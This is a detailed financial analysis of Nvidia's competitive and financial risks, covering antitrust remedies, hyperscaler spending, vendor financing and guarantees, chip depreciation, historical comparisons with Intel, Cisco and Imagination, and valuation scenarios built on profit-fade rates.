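Only the Chinese case has produced a finding, and it is the hardest to separate from politics. China approved the purchase of Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia didn't tie its GPUs to Mellanox's network equipment, kept supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, and kept its products working with those of rivals. In 2025 the regulator said Nvidia had broken the law and these conditions, but didn't say how. Nvidia says it complies with the law in all respects. If the complaint is about supply, Nvidia could hardly have met that condition without breaking American export rules. After Trump met Xi Jinping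 in the autumn of 2025, the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies, but by the end of that year the regulator hadn't announced that it was closing this one.

An older case against Intel suggests how long this could take. AMD complained to the European Commission in 2000 that Intel was paying computer makers to avoid AMD's processors. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, a court annulled the decision in 2022, and the Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million in 2023. Merger cases can move faster. The Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying the British chip designer Arm, and Nvidia abandoned the deal within about two months, at a cost of $1.36 billion.

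### Which remedies would cut Nvidia's profit

Competition fines would hardly matter to Nvidia. European law caps them at 10% of worldwide yearly sales, which would be $21.6 billion on fiscal 2026 revenue, or 30 days of net profit at the current rate. China's cap is also 10%, but its regulator has usually counted only sales in China. Nvidia's were $17.1 billion in fiscal 2025, so a fine on that basis would be at most $1.7 billion.

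An order to treat all customers alike in allocating chips would also cost Nvidia little during the shortage, because it sells everything it can make. Later, the order would let customers buy from AMD or Google more freely and bargain harder with Nvidia, because they would no longer fear losing their place in the queue.

A ban on tying would put networking sales at risk. Networking made up about 16% of data-centre revenue in late 2025, and the same share today would be about $17 billion a quarter. If customers moved 25% of that spending to other suppliers, Nvidia would lose about $4 billion a quarter, or less than 4% of its revenue. Many customers would stay because the parts work well together. But a ban would also make it easier for rivals to sell accelerators to data centres that already use Nvidia's network. That could reduce Nvidia's GPU sales, which bring in far more money than networking.

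The remedies that would hurt Nvidia most are those that make rival chips more useful. An authority could strike out the CUDA licence clause on translating compiled code, or require Nvidia to open its fast chip-to-chip links to any competitor on fair terms. In the earlier pricing example, when a rival raised its system's output from 60% to 80% of Nvidia's, the most Nvidia could charge fell from $30,000 to $17,500. No single remedy would improve a rival's system that much, and AI agents and AMD's engineers may do so first. Still, an order that caused even a quarter of that price drop would cost Nvidia about $3,000 on every $30,000 system each year, far more in total than any fine.

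## Whether Nvidia's customers can keep paying

Nvidia's profit could fall even if it outdoes every rival, because customers buy accelerators only while they expect to earn money with them. Most of today's orders are to expand computing capacity, and those orders can shrink even while the use of AI keeps growing.

Suppose a cloud company owns 1,000 racks, retires 200 a year and sees demand grow by 50%. It needs 1,500 racks, so it buys 700. The next year demand grows by 20%, so the company needs 1,800 racks and buys 500. Nvidia's sales to it fall by 29%, although Nvidia supplied every rack and the company serves more users than ever. Demand would have had to grow by a third to keep orders at 700. Economists call this effect of slower growth on investment the accelerator principle.

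### What the hyperscalers spend, and where the money comes from

The market researcher TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to spend $957 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. Five of them are American (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and four are Chinese. TrendForce expects their spending to rise 60% in 2027, to over $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

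Operating cash flow is the money a company takes in from running its business, before it pays for buildings and equipment. In 2025 Amazon had an operating cash flow of $139.5 billion and spent $128 billion, or 92% of it, on property and equipment. As of February 2026, it planned to spend about $200 billion that year. Arete Research, a London firm, projects that the largest cloud companies together will spend nearly all of their operating cash flow on capital expenditure in 2026 (Saxena, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, 2026). Arete also projects a $600 billion gap, presumably between later spending plans and the cash available for them.

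The credit-rating agency S&P is gloomier. It expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX to spend over $1.3 trillion in 2027. According to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026), S&P thinks they will spend more than their operations bring in in both 2026 and 2027, and that their free cash flow will not recover until 2029.

These companies can borrow, most of them cheaply, but once a company has used up its own cash, its budget depends on lenders and shareholders as well as its managers. If spending equals cash flow in 2026, then grows 60% in 2027 while cash flow grows 25%, the companies would have to raise about 22% of their 2027 spending from outside, or nearly $300 billion on S&P's total. Murugaboopathy and Dogra (2026), in *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech’s free cash flow under pressure*, found in July that the hyperscalers were starting to show returns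 on AI, so investors have some reason to keep supplying money.

Hyperscalers have accounted for about 52% of Nvidia's sales so far this fiscal year. If their purchases grow 60%, in line with TrendForce's forecast, other customers' purchases would have to grow about 90% for Nvidia to reach its forecast of 75% sales growth. Those customers include the cloud start-ups that depend most on borrowed money.

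### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to spend

Hyperscalers justify much of their spending by pointing to signed contracts. Their backlog of these contracts has reached $2.5 trillion, according to a headline carried in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). A few AI labs account for a large part of it. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft and reportedly $300 billion from Oracle.

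OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year in early December. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that it had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years, which averages $175 billion a year, or 3.5 times those sales. Press reports in February 2026 put its target lower, at $600 billion by 2030, which is still about $120 billion a year. OpenAI also loses money. Microsoft's share of the losses cut Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025, which implies that OpenAI lost around $10–12 billion in that quarter.

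Anthropic has grown faster. It said in April 2026 that its annualized sales had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and they have risen since. Its computing commitments total roughly $800 billion, based on an estimate that its $400 billion commitment for Google's chips and cloud is about half of them. Neither company has made a profit over a full year, so both need investors' money as well as customers'. Anthropic can raise money from investors more easily at the moment, with its shares at a record.

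Colette Kress expects the major AI labs to contribute about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2026, or close to $60 billion if Nvidia meets its forecast for this quarter. If a lab missed its targets, Nvidia would lose more than that lab's own share of sales, because hyperscalers are also building data centres based on their contracts with the lab.

### The largest customers in Nvidia's accounts

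Nvidia's October report is late, so the accounts for the quarter to July are the latest to show how concentrated its sales are. One direct customer accounted for 16% of that quarter's revenue, or about $15 billion, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). Over the first half of the fiscal year, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue, about $78 billion in total. In fiscal 2026, one direct customer had accounted for 22%.

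Nvidia doesn't name these customers, and they may not be the companies that use the chips. Nvidia counts distributors and the manufacturers that assemble servers as direct customers. A cloud company that orders its servers from such a manufacturer is an indirect customer. The 16% could therefore be one hyperscaler's purchases or a server maker's orders for several.

Sales by type of buyer are a better guide to the risk. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's products in the October quarter. If they cut their purchases by 25%, Nvidia would lose about $15 billion in sales each quarter, or 13% of its total sales.

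### How Nvidia finances its buyers

Nvidia uses several methods to support customers that can't raise enough money alone. The simplest is to buy their shares. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as in the same period a year earlier and almost as much as it spent buying back its own (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*).

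Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of a lab's shares and the lab spends all the money on Nvidia's systems. Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue and, at its usual margin, $7.5 billion of gross profit. The shares don't count as a cost, because Nvidia still owns them. Nvidia has its $10 billion back and has paid its suppliers $2.5 billion, so it has in effect swapped hardware that cost $2.5 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. If the lab fails, Nvidia has to write off the $10 billion, which wipes out the earlier profit and leaves it with an overall loss of $2.5 billion.

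During a shortage the loss would be larger than that, because Nvidia could have sold the same systems to someone else for cash. But the shortage also means the investment probably added little to Nvidia's sales. Financing will matter more to its revenue when supply catches up and some buyers can order only with Nvidia's help.

Nvidia also promises to rent capacity from companies that buy its chips. Nvidia (2026) reported $36 billion of these agreements in July, in four steps:

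1. A cloud company buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia commits to renting computing time on them.
2. The cloud company looks for other tenants. If one offers a better price, the company can stop serving Nvidia and rent to that tenant instead.
3. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other tenants, or its own researchers, use the capacity.
4. If the business does well enough, Nvidia gets a share of the revenue from outside tenants.

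The cloud company gets a minimum income that it can show to its bank. In September 2025, for example, CoreWeave signed an order initially worth $6.3 billion that requires Nvidia to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until April 2032. Such promises cost Nvidia little while computing is scarce. They become expensive when cloud companies can't find customers, and Nvidia's own sales would probably be falling then too.

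Nvidia has also agreed to lease $20 billion of data-centre space for terms of about fifteen years, and expects to pass that space on to other companies. It sometimes gets more than chip sales in return for its support. In the July quarter it received warrants, which it valued at $824 million, to buy shares in publicly traded companies. AMD, by contrast, gives warrants to its customers.

Guarantees are the largest item. If a tenant stops paying rent on its data centre, Nvidia pays part of what the tenant owes. The most Nvidia could have to pay was $118 billion in October, up from $108.5 billion in the July accounts. The July figure already included the $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI that Nvidia signed in August.

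### From an investment in OpenAI to Nvidia's revenue

The OpenAI deal shows how the money is supposed to move.

1. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI as part of a $110 billion funding round.
2. In August an OpenAI affiliate arranged to lease 4.25 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Pike County, Ohio, from SB Energy, a company backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of the rent and power payments, which makes it easier for SB Energy to borrow the money to build.
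3. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions. At Nvidia's figure of $40 billion a gigawatt, filling it would take orders of about $170 billion.
4. SB Energy will build the site in nine phases and expects to finish the first in fiscal 2029. Nvidia will report the revenue as it delivers the systems.
5. OpenAI pays rent for 20 years out of its sales to users. If it defaults, Nvidia pays, up to a limit that rises as each phase opens and falls over the life of each lease.

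At a gross margin of 72.5%, Nvidia would make about $123 billion of gross profit on $170 billion of systems. Even if it had to pay the full $105 billion under the guarantee, it would have about $18 billion left before research and other expenses. The guarantee also ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

But the guarantee doesn't pay for the chips, so OpenAI, or whoever owns the hardware, still has to find $170 billion, more than three times OpenAI's yearly sales. Kress said in November that the guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). This condition protects Nvidia from paying for an empty site, but it means the orders depend on lenders who may be less confident than Nvidia.

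Nvidia had paid nothing on any guarantee by 25 October. This is weak evidence that the guarantees are safe, because most cover leases that haven't begun.

### The comparison with telecom suppliers

Critics compare Nvidia's deals to those made around 2000, when companies that made telephone and internet equipment lent money to the start-ups that bought it. Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had promised customers up to $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, about 24% of its yearly sales. One customer, Winstar, went bankrupt in April 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million. Lucent's sales fell from $34 billion in its 2000 fiscal year to about $12 billion in 2002, mostly because phone companies stopped buying and partly because it had spun off its chip division, Agere.

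The table compares Nvidia's support for customers with its sales of $361.7 billion over the past four quarters.

| Form of support | Amount | Share of yearly sales |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought in nine months to October 2026 | $58.1bn | 16% |
| Further share purchases promised, July | $25bn | 7% |
| Guarantees, maximum, October | $118bn | 33% |
| Promises to rent back capacity, July | $36bn | 10% |
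| Leases to pass on to others, July | $20bn | 6% |

Nvidia's guarantees, rental promises and leases add up to $174 billion, or 48% of its yearly sales, which is twice Lucent's proportion. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* probably counts much the same items, and it calls Nvidia "something of a central bank" for these companies.

In a November 2025 memo to analysts, Nvidia rejected the comparison with Lucent and said it didn't rely on financing its customers to increase revenue. At the time it had invested under $5 billion in nine months, about 3% of its sales in that period. A year later the share was 20%, so its argument is now much weaker.

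Nvidia's better defence is its profit. Lucent earned about $1.2 billion in its 2000 fiscal year, so its promises came to nearly seven years of profit. Nvidia's promises of $174 billion come to eight months of profit at the October quarter's pace, and it would have to pay much of that sum only in the 2030s, if at all. Bad debts on this scale could cost shareholders a year's profit, but they are unlikely to threaten the company's survival.

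The greater danger is that Nvidia would take several losses at once. An analyst whom Osmonbekov cites calls the company "double exposed" if the boom slows, because it would sell fewer chips and its stakes in AI companies would lose value. Its guarantees and supply contracts could also cost it money.

Nvidia has become more careful about financing, and Kress said it would stay selective, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). This lowers Nvidia's possible losses, but it may also slow the buyers whose purchases have to grow 90% next year. In Mawson's report, Nigel Green, who runs the financial advisory firm deVere, thinks Nvidia's value could double but questions whether customers can keep financing data centres at this rate.

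### How long an accelerator stays useful

Whether customers earn enough to keep buying depends heavily on how long each chip brings in money. A company that buys equipment deducts the price from its profit over the years it expects to use the equipment, which accountants call depreciation. The table shows this calculation for $100 billion of accelerators. The last row gives the yearly income, after power and other running costs, that the buyer would need for a 10% annual return.

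| | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly depreciation | $33.3bn | $16.7bn |
| Value left in the accounts after three years | nothing | $50bn |
| Yearly income needed for a 10% return | $40.2bn | $23.0bn |

A company that spreads the cost of $100 billion of chips over six years reports $16.7 billion more profit in each of the first three years than one that spreads it over three. If the chips are worthless after three years, the first company has to write off the remaining $50 billion. The gap grows if the companies keep buying. With $100 billion of purchases every year, the deduction in the third year would be $100 billion under the three-year schedule and $50 billion under the six-year one. If spending stayed level, the two deductions would be equal by the sixth year, so assuming a longer life raises reported profit most while spending is growing.

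Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that customers write its GPUs off over four to six years because the chips stay in use that long. Customers disagree with one another about how long their servers will last. In 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half.

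The price of renting an H100, one of Nvidia's older chips, on a one-year contract rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. A chip rented all year would bring in about $15,000 at the lower price and $21,000 at the higher one. The H100 originally cost about $25,000, though its owner also had to pay for the server, the network and the building. The Hopper lease renewals that Kress described in November are further evidence that older chips still earn money. On this evidence, a three-year life is too pessimistic for chips bought in 2023.

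Those prices come from a shortage, however, and were falling before it began. Cloud companies charged several times as much for an H100 in 2023 as in October 2025. Once buyers can get enough new chips, an old one will be worth no more than the new hardware that does the same work. A Rubin GPU costs about $113,000 with the equipment around it. If it did ten times the work of an H100, the new hardware needed to replace one H100 would cost about $11,300. A buyer would pay less than that for a used H100 because it needs more power for the same work.

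The cost of electricity alone won't force many old chips out of use. An H100 and its cooling draw about 1.4 kilowatts, which costs roughly 11 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so an owner with spare power would keep it running even if rental prices fell by four-fifths. An owner who can't get more power might replace working chips after three or four years, because new ones could produce far more tokens with the same electricity.

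If chips last three years instead of six, customers would need almost twice the yearly income to justify each purchase. Nvidia could benefit for a while, because customers would replace a third of their chips each year instead of a sixth. But they would reorder only if the first set earned back its cost, and nobody will know before 2029 whether chips bought at 2026 prices have done that.

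## How fast exceptional profits fade, and what that does to Nvidia's value

Nobody can say when Nvidia's profit will fall, or whether rivals, governments or customers short of money will do most to cut it. But many other companies have earned unusually high profits, and economists have measured how quickly those profits fell.

### Yearly rates of fade

High profits attract competitors, who push prices down, while owners close or reorganise businesses that earn too little. Both effects should move profitability toward a normal level. Fama and French (2000), in *Forecasting Profitability and Earnings*, estimated that the gap between a company's profitability and its normal level closes by about 38% a year. Their sample had an average of 2,304 companies a year from 1964 to 1995, according to a summary by LeCompte on the investment research site CXO Advisory. The gap closed faster for companies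 further from normal, which suggests that Nvidia's profitability, which is far above normal, could fall faster than average.

In *Competitive Advantage Period*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) found a slower fade in American companies from 1970 to 2024. They compared each company's return on invested capital, which is its operating profit after tax divided by the money tied up in the business, with its return five years later. For chip companies the correlation was 0.24, so on average about 24% of the gap between a company's return and the average return was left after five years. If the gap shrinks by the same fraction every year, it shrinks by 1 − 0.24^(1/5), or about 25%, a year.

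Comparing returns only one year apart gives a fade of 37% for chip companies, almost the same as Fama and French's estimate. Mauboussin and Callahan distrust one-year comparisons because they are noisy. When an ordinary year follows a lucky one, the company appears to have lost an advantage.

A normal chip company still does well. The industry as a whole earned 20.3% a year on its capital over the period. Damodaran put Nvidia's return at 64% when its net margin was 53%, so a return of 20% on the same capital would mean a net margin of about 17%, close to AMD's 18%. The 17% is only a rough figure because Damodaran measured the return on shareholders' money, which isn't quite the same as the return on capital.

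The table applies several rates of fade to a company whose net margin starts at 55% and whose normal margin is 17%.

| Yearly fade | Where the rate comes from | Half of the gap gone after | Net margin after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | All companies, Fama and French | 1.5 years | 20% |
| 25% | Chip companies, Mauboussin and Callahan | 2.4 years | 26% |
| 20% | Information technology, Mauboussin and Callahan | 3.1 years | 29% |
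| 10% | Food and household goods, Mauboussin and Callahan | 6.6 years | 39% |

Nvidia's high profits might last longer than the average for chip companies. Large companies have kept their returns longer than small ones since the mid-1980s, and advantages have lasted longer since 2000 than they did in the 1990s, when the data used by Fama and French ended. Mauboussin and Callahan cite research that attributes this to regulation that favours established companies and to complex in-house software that rivals struggle to copy. They also found 2,790 cases of a company staying in the top fifth for ten consecutive years, though some companies appear many times. These companies stood out more for high margins than for efficient use of capital. Their median margin was 2.8 times that of all companies, and their sales per dollar of capital were 1.4 times as high.

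### The competitive advantage period

A company's cost of capital is the discount rate for all the money invested in it, and if it has little debt, that is about the same as the rate on its shares. Mauboussin and Callahan define the competitive advantage period as the time during which a company can earn more than its cost of capital on new investments. They simplify a formula from Miller and Modigliani's 1961 paper to show what each extra year is worth:

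V = E/k + I × (R − k) × T / (k × (1 + k))

E is yearly profit, k the cost of capital, I the amount the company invests each year, R its return on that investment and T the competitive advantage period in years. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year and invests $5 billion a year at a return of 30%, with a cost of capital of 10%. Its present profit is worth $100 billion, and its new investments add $91 billion if its advantage lasts ten years, or $45 billion if it lasts five.

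Mauboussin and Callahan also used a fuller version of the formula to work backwards from Microsoft's share price of about $370 in March 2026, and got a period of 17 to 18 years. They expect the period to be between 5 and 20 years for most growing or mature companies.

The formula has a serious weakness when applied to Nvidia. It limits only the profit on new investment and assumes that the present profit, E, is permanent, which investors doubt.

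### Intel, Cisco and Imagination

Intel lost an advantage in software and manufacturing, Cisco was the main equipment supplier in an investment boom, and Imagination Technologies, a British designer of graphics circuits, lost its biggest customer when that customer switched to its own chips.

| Company | Position | P/E | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, end of 2021 | Net margin of 25% | about 11 | 61% in three years |
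| Cisco, March 2000 | Net margin of 14% | over 200 | nearly 90% by late 2002 |
| Imagination, April 2017 | About half of revenue from Apple | not meaningful | 62% in one day |
| Nvidia, 4 December 2026 | Net margin of 56%, half of sales to hyperscalers | about 13 | 42% since 6 October |

Most PC and server software since the 1980s has run on x86, the instruction set that Intel introduced in 1978. A customer who switched to a different kind of processor had to replace or rewrite programs, much as Nvidia's customers have to rewrite kernels when they switch. Intel's gross margin stayed above 55% every year from 2008 to 2021.

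But AMD has a licence to make x86 processors, so customers could switch to AMD without changing their software. For years that hardly mattered, because Intel's factories were better. Then Intel's new manufacturing process arrived years late, and from 2019 TSMC, which had overtaken Intel, made AMD's best processors. AMD went from under 1% of x86 server processors in 2017 to about a quarter by late 2024. Apple began moving its Mac computers to its own chips in 2020, and Amazon was already renting out servers with its own processors.

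Intel earned about $20 billion a year from 2018 to 2021, so its profit gave no sign of trouble during the first four years of AMD's recovery. Profit then fell to $8.0 billion in 2022 and $1.7 billion in 2023, and in 2024 Intel lost $18.8 billion, much of it in write-downs. The end of the pandemic boom in PC sales caused part of the drop.

If AI agents make it cheap to move software off CUDA, Nvidia will be in Intel's position, with a rival whose chips run the same programs. It would then have to stay ahead on performance and supply alone. Nvidia is safer than Intel in one respect, because it owns no chip factories. Between 2021 and 2023, Intel's sales fell 31% and its profit fell 92%, because a half-empty factory costs nearly as much to run as a full one. Nvidia can cut its orders when sales fall, though not the $390 billion of supplies it has already promised to buy. It also uses the same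 factories as AMD and Google, so it is unlikely to fall behind them in manufacturing, but it can't count on a lead either.

Cisco made the equipment that directs traffic on the internet. On 27 March 2000 its market value reached $555.5 billion, the highest in the world, according to Tiarsmith's *In March 2000, Cisco Briefly Became The World's Most Valuable Company* (2026). Analysts expected its sales to grow more than 35% a year for the next two years, according to Sherwood News' *After a quarter century, Cisco surpasses dot-com bubble closing high*.

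| Fiscal year (to July) | Sales | Net profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $18.9bn | $2.7bn |
| 2001 | $22.3bn | −$1.0bn |
| 2002 | $18.9bn | $1.9bn |
| 2003 | $18.9bn | $3.6bn |
| 2004 | $22.0bn | $4.4bn |

These figures come from Cisco's *2004 Annual Report to Shareholders* (2004). Cisco's sales fell 15% in fiscal 2002 and didn't clearly pass their 2001 level until later in the decade, although people often say that its business kept growing while its shares collapsed. Its profit recovered sooner and was a third higher in fiscal 2003 than in the boom year of 2000. In the latest quarter, Cisco's sales were $18.5 billion (24/7 Wall St.'s *Cisco Q1 2027* (2026)), almost as much as in all of fiscal 2000.

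Yet the shares did not close above their 2000 peak until December 2025. The company was then still worth about $250 billion less than at the peak, because it had bought back so many shares. In May 2026 Fortune (2026) put its value at over $450 billion, still below the record. Shareholders at the peak had paid over 200 times profit, a price no ordinary success could justify.

Like Cisco, Nvidia sells equipment for a building boom, and its customers could stop building just as suddenly as Cisco's did. But Nvidia's shares are much cheaper relative to profit. At Cisco's peak multiple, Nvidia's present profit would make it worth about $54 trillion. Nvidia's profit margin is also so high that it probably has more room to fall than to rise, whereas Cisco's had room to rise after the crash. Intel is the better warning, because its shares looked cheap at 11 times profit in 2021 and the profit then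 disappeared.

Imagination designed the graphics circuits in every iPhone from 2007. Apple paid it a licence fee and a royalty to use the designs in its own processors. In April 2017 Imagination announced that Apple would stop using its designs in new products within 15 months to two years. Imagination's shares fell 62% that day, although it had not yet lost any revenue. A Chinese-backed investment fund bought the company for £550 million later that year. Apple's first graphics design of its own appeared in the iPhone that September. Apple signed a new licence with Imagination in 2020, so it never became completely independent of the company.

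Hyperscalers account for about as large a part of Nvidia's sales as Apple did of Imagination's, and most of them design chips. But they are several companies rather than one, and their cloud customers often ask specifically for Nvidia's chips. Google has used its own chips for eleven years and still buys Nvidia's. Apple could also replace Imagination's designs without finding a new factory, because TSMC already made its processors. But a hyperscaler that wants more of its own accelerators has to find memory and packaging capacity that Nvidia hasn't reserved.

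### Four scenarios for a $1 trillion market

Suppose customers spend $1 trillion a year on accelerators and the equipment that connects them. The 2027 forecasts from Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD already add up to roughly $850–900 billion, and Nvidia's part is about 80% of that.

| Nvidia's share | Sales | Profit at a 55% net margin | Profit at a 35% net margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $800bn | $440bn | $280bn |
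| 50% | $500bn | $275bn | $175bn |

If the market reaches $1 trillion a year, a price war that cut Nvidia's net margin from 55% to 35% would reduce its annual profit by $160 billion. A fall in its market share from 80% to 50% would reduce it by $165 billion. Rivals could therefore do about as much damage by forcing prices down as by taking three-eighths of Nvidia's sales. Either setback would still leave Nvidia with slightly more profit than the $261 billion a year it earns at its present pace.

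To turn a year's profit into a market value, split the net margin into a normal part of 17% and an extra part that fades. If S is the first year's sales, m the starting margin, n the normal margin, f the yearly fade, g the growth of sales and r the discount rate, then

V = S × [ n/(r − g) + (m − n)/(r − g + f × (1 + g)) ]

The normal part uses the earlier formula for steadily growing cash. The extra part has a larger denominator because it shrinks by f every year while sales grow by g. As in the earlier estimates, the discount rate is 10%, sales grow 3% a year, and all profit counts as cash for the owners.

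With an 80% share, a 55% margin and a 25% fade, the normal profit is $136 billion and is worth 136/0.07, or $1.94 trillion. The extra profit is $304 billion in the first year and is worth 304/0.3275, or $0.93 trillion. The total is $2.87 trillion.

The table uses a fast fade rate of 25% and a slow one of 10%, the slowest that Mauboussin and Callahan found in any industry. The last column shows how long Nvidia would have to keep its starting margin, before it dropped to 17% all at once, to be worth $3.34 trillion, its value on 4 December.

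| Share and net margin | Fast fade | Slow fade | No fade | Years at full margin that fit the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 55% | $2.87tn | $3.70tn | $6.29tn | 6 |
| 80%, 35% | $2.38tn | $2.78tn | $4.00tn | 17 |
| 50%, 55% | $1.79tn | $2.31tn | $3.93tn | 23 |
| 50%, 35% | $1.49tn | $1.73tn | $2.50tn | never |

The current price fits a moderate rate of fade only in the best of the four scenarios, with exceptional profits shrinking by about 14% a year. That is slower than at a typical chip company and close to the rate for medical equipment makers. If Nvidia loses either its market share or its profit margin, the price makes sense only if the remaining exceptional profits hardly fade at all. Even in the best scenario, October's record value of $5.8 trillion made sense only if exceptional profits faded by under 1% a year.

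Chip companies have usually lost exceptional profits quickly enough to justify a P/E as low as Nvidia's.

A price war and a loss of market share reduce Nvidia's first-year profit by about the same amount, but the loss of share lowers its value more. Losing share takes away part of the normal profit, which would have lasted, while a price war takes away extra profit that was going to fade anyway. If the extra profit fades slowly, the price war lowers Nvidia's value by 25%, and the loss of share lowers it by 38%.

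That result assumes customers still spend $1 trillion after prices fall. If costs per system didn't change, Nvidia would have to cut prices by about 42% for its net margin to drop to 35%, and customers would have to buy 72% more equipment to keep the market at $1 trillion. If they bought no more than before, Nvidia's sales would be $466 billion and its profit $163 billion. With a slow fade in exceptional profits, its value would then be $1.6 trillion, and the price war would be worse for Nvidia than losing three-eighths of its sales.

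The values also depend heavily on the choice of 17% as the normal margin. At 10%, the best scenario is worth $2.2 trillion with a fast fade and $3.2 trillion with a slow one. At 25%, it is worth $3.6 trillion with a fast fade and $4.2 trillion with a slow one. The method also ignores the money Nvidia would have to reinvest to keep growing, and including it would lower the values for an 80% share by about $290 billion. The scenarios leave out Nvidia's gaming business and its stakes in other companies, which would offset some of that reduction.

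### The discount rate and the size of the market

A small change in the discount rate can reverse the conclusion about the price. The table shows the best scenario.

| Discount rate | Fast fade | Slow fade | Yearly fade that fits $3.34tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $3.71tn | $4.71tn | 43% |
| 10% | $2.87tn | $3.70tn | 14% |
| 12% | $2.39tn | $3.09tn | 7% |

At a discount rate of 8%, Nvidia's shares would be worth their price even if its profit faded faster than Fama and French found for the average company. But at 12%, they would be worth it only if Nvidia's advantage lasted longer than is usual in any industry Mauboussin and Callahan studied.

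Ten-year American government bonds yielded 5.02% on 4 December. In April, Damodaran estimated that investors wanted another 4.75% for owning shares, which implies a required return of 9.8% on a share of average risk. Nvidia's price usually moves more than the market does. If its risk is one and a half times the average, its required return is about 12%, although Damodaran used 9% for Nvidia a year ago. Bond yields could rise further. According to Xinhua, investors see about a 95% chance that short-term interest rates will rise this week, and expect two more rises in 2027.

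Nvidia's value in each scenario is proportional to the size of the market. For Nvidia to be worth $3.34 trillion with an 80% share and a 35% margin, the market would have to be $1.2 trillion if exceptional profits fade slowly, or $1.4 trillion if they fade fast. With a 50% share and a 55% margin, it would have to be $1.4 trillion or $1.9 trillion. If the market shrank to $600 billion, Nvidia would be worth only $1.7–2.2 trillion even in the best scenario.

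On the morning of 4 December, Nvidia's shares dropped while most American shares rose. AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reports that investors were already questioning whether AI can earn enough to justify the spending on chips.

Past growth is a poor guide to how large the market will get. Mauboussin and Callahan looked at American companies whose sales had grown at least 20% a year for three years. Over the next three years, only about 30% kept up that pace, and sales fell at 22%. Among companies that had grown at least 44% a year, about one in five did so again over the next three. If Nvidia meets its forecast, its sales will have grown about 90% a year over the three years to January 2027.
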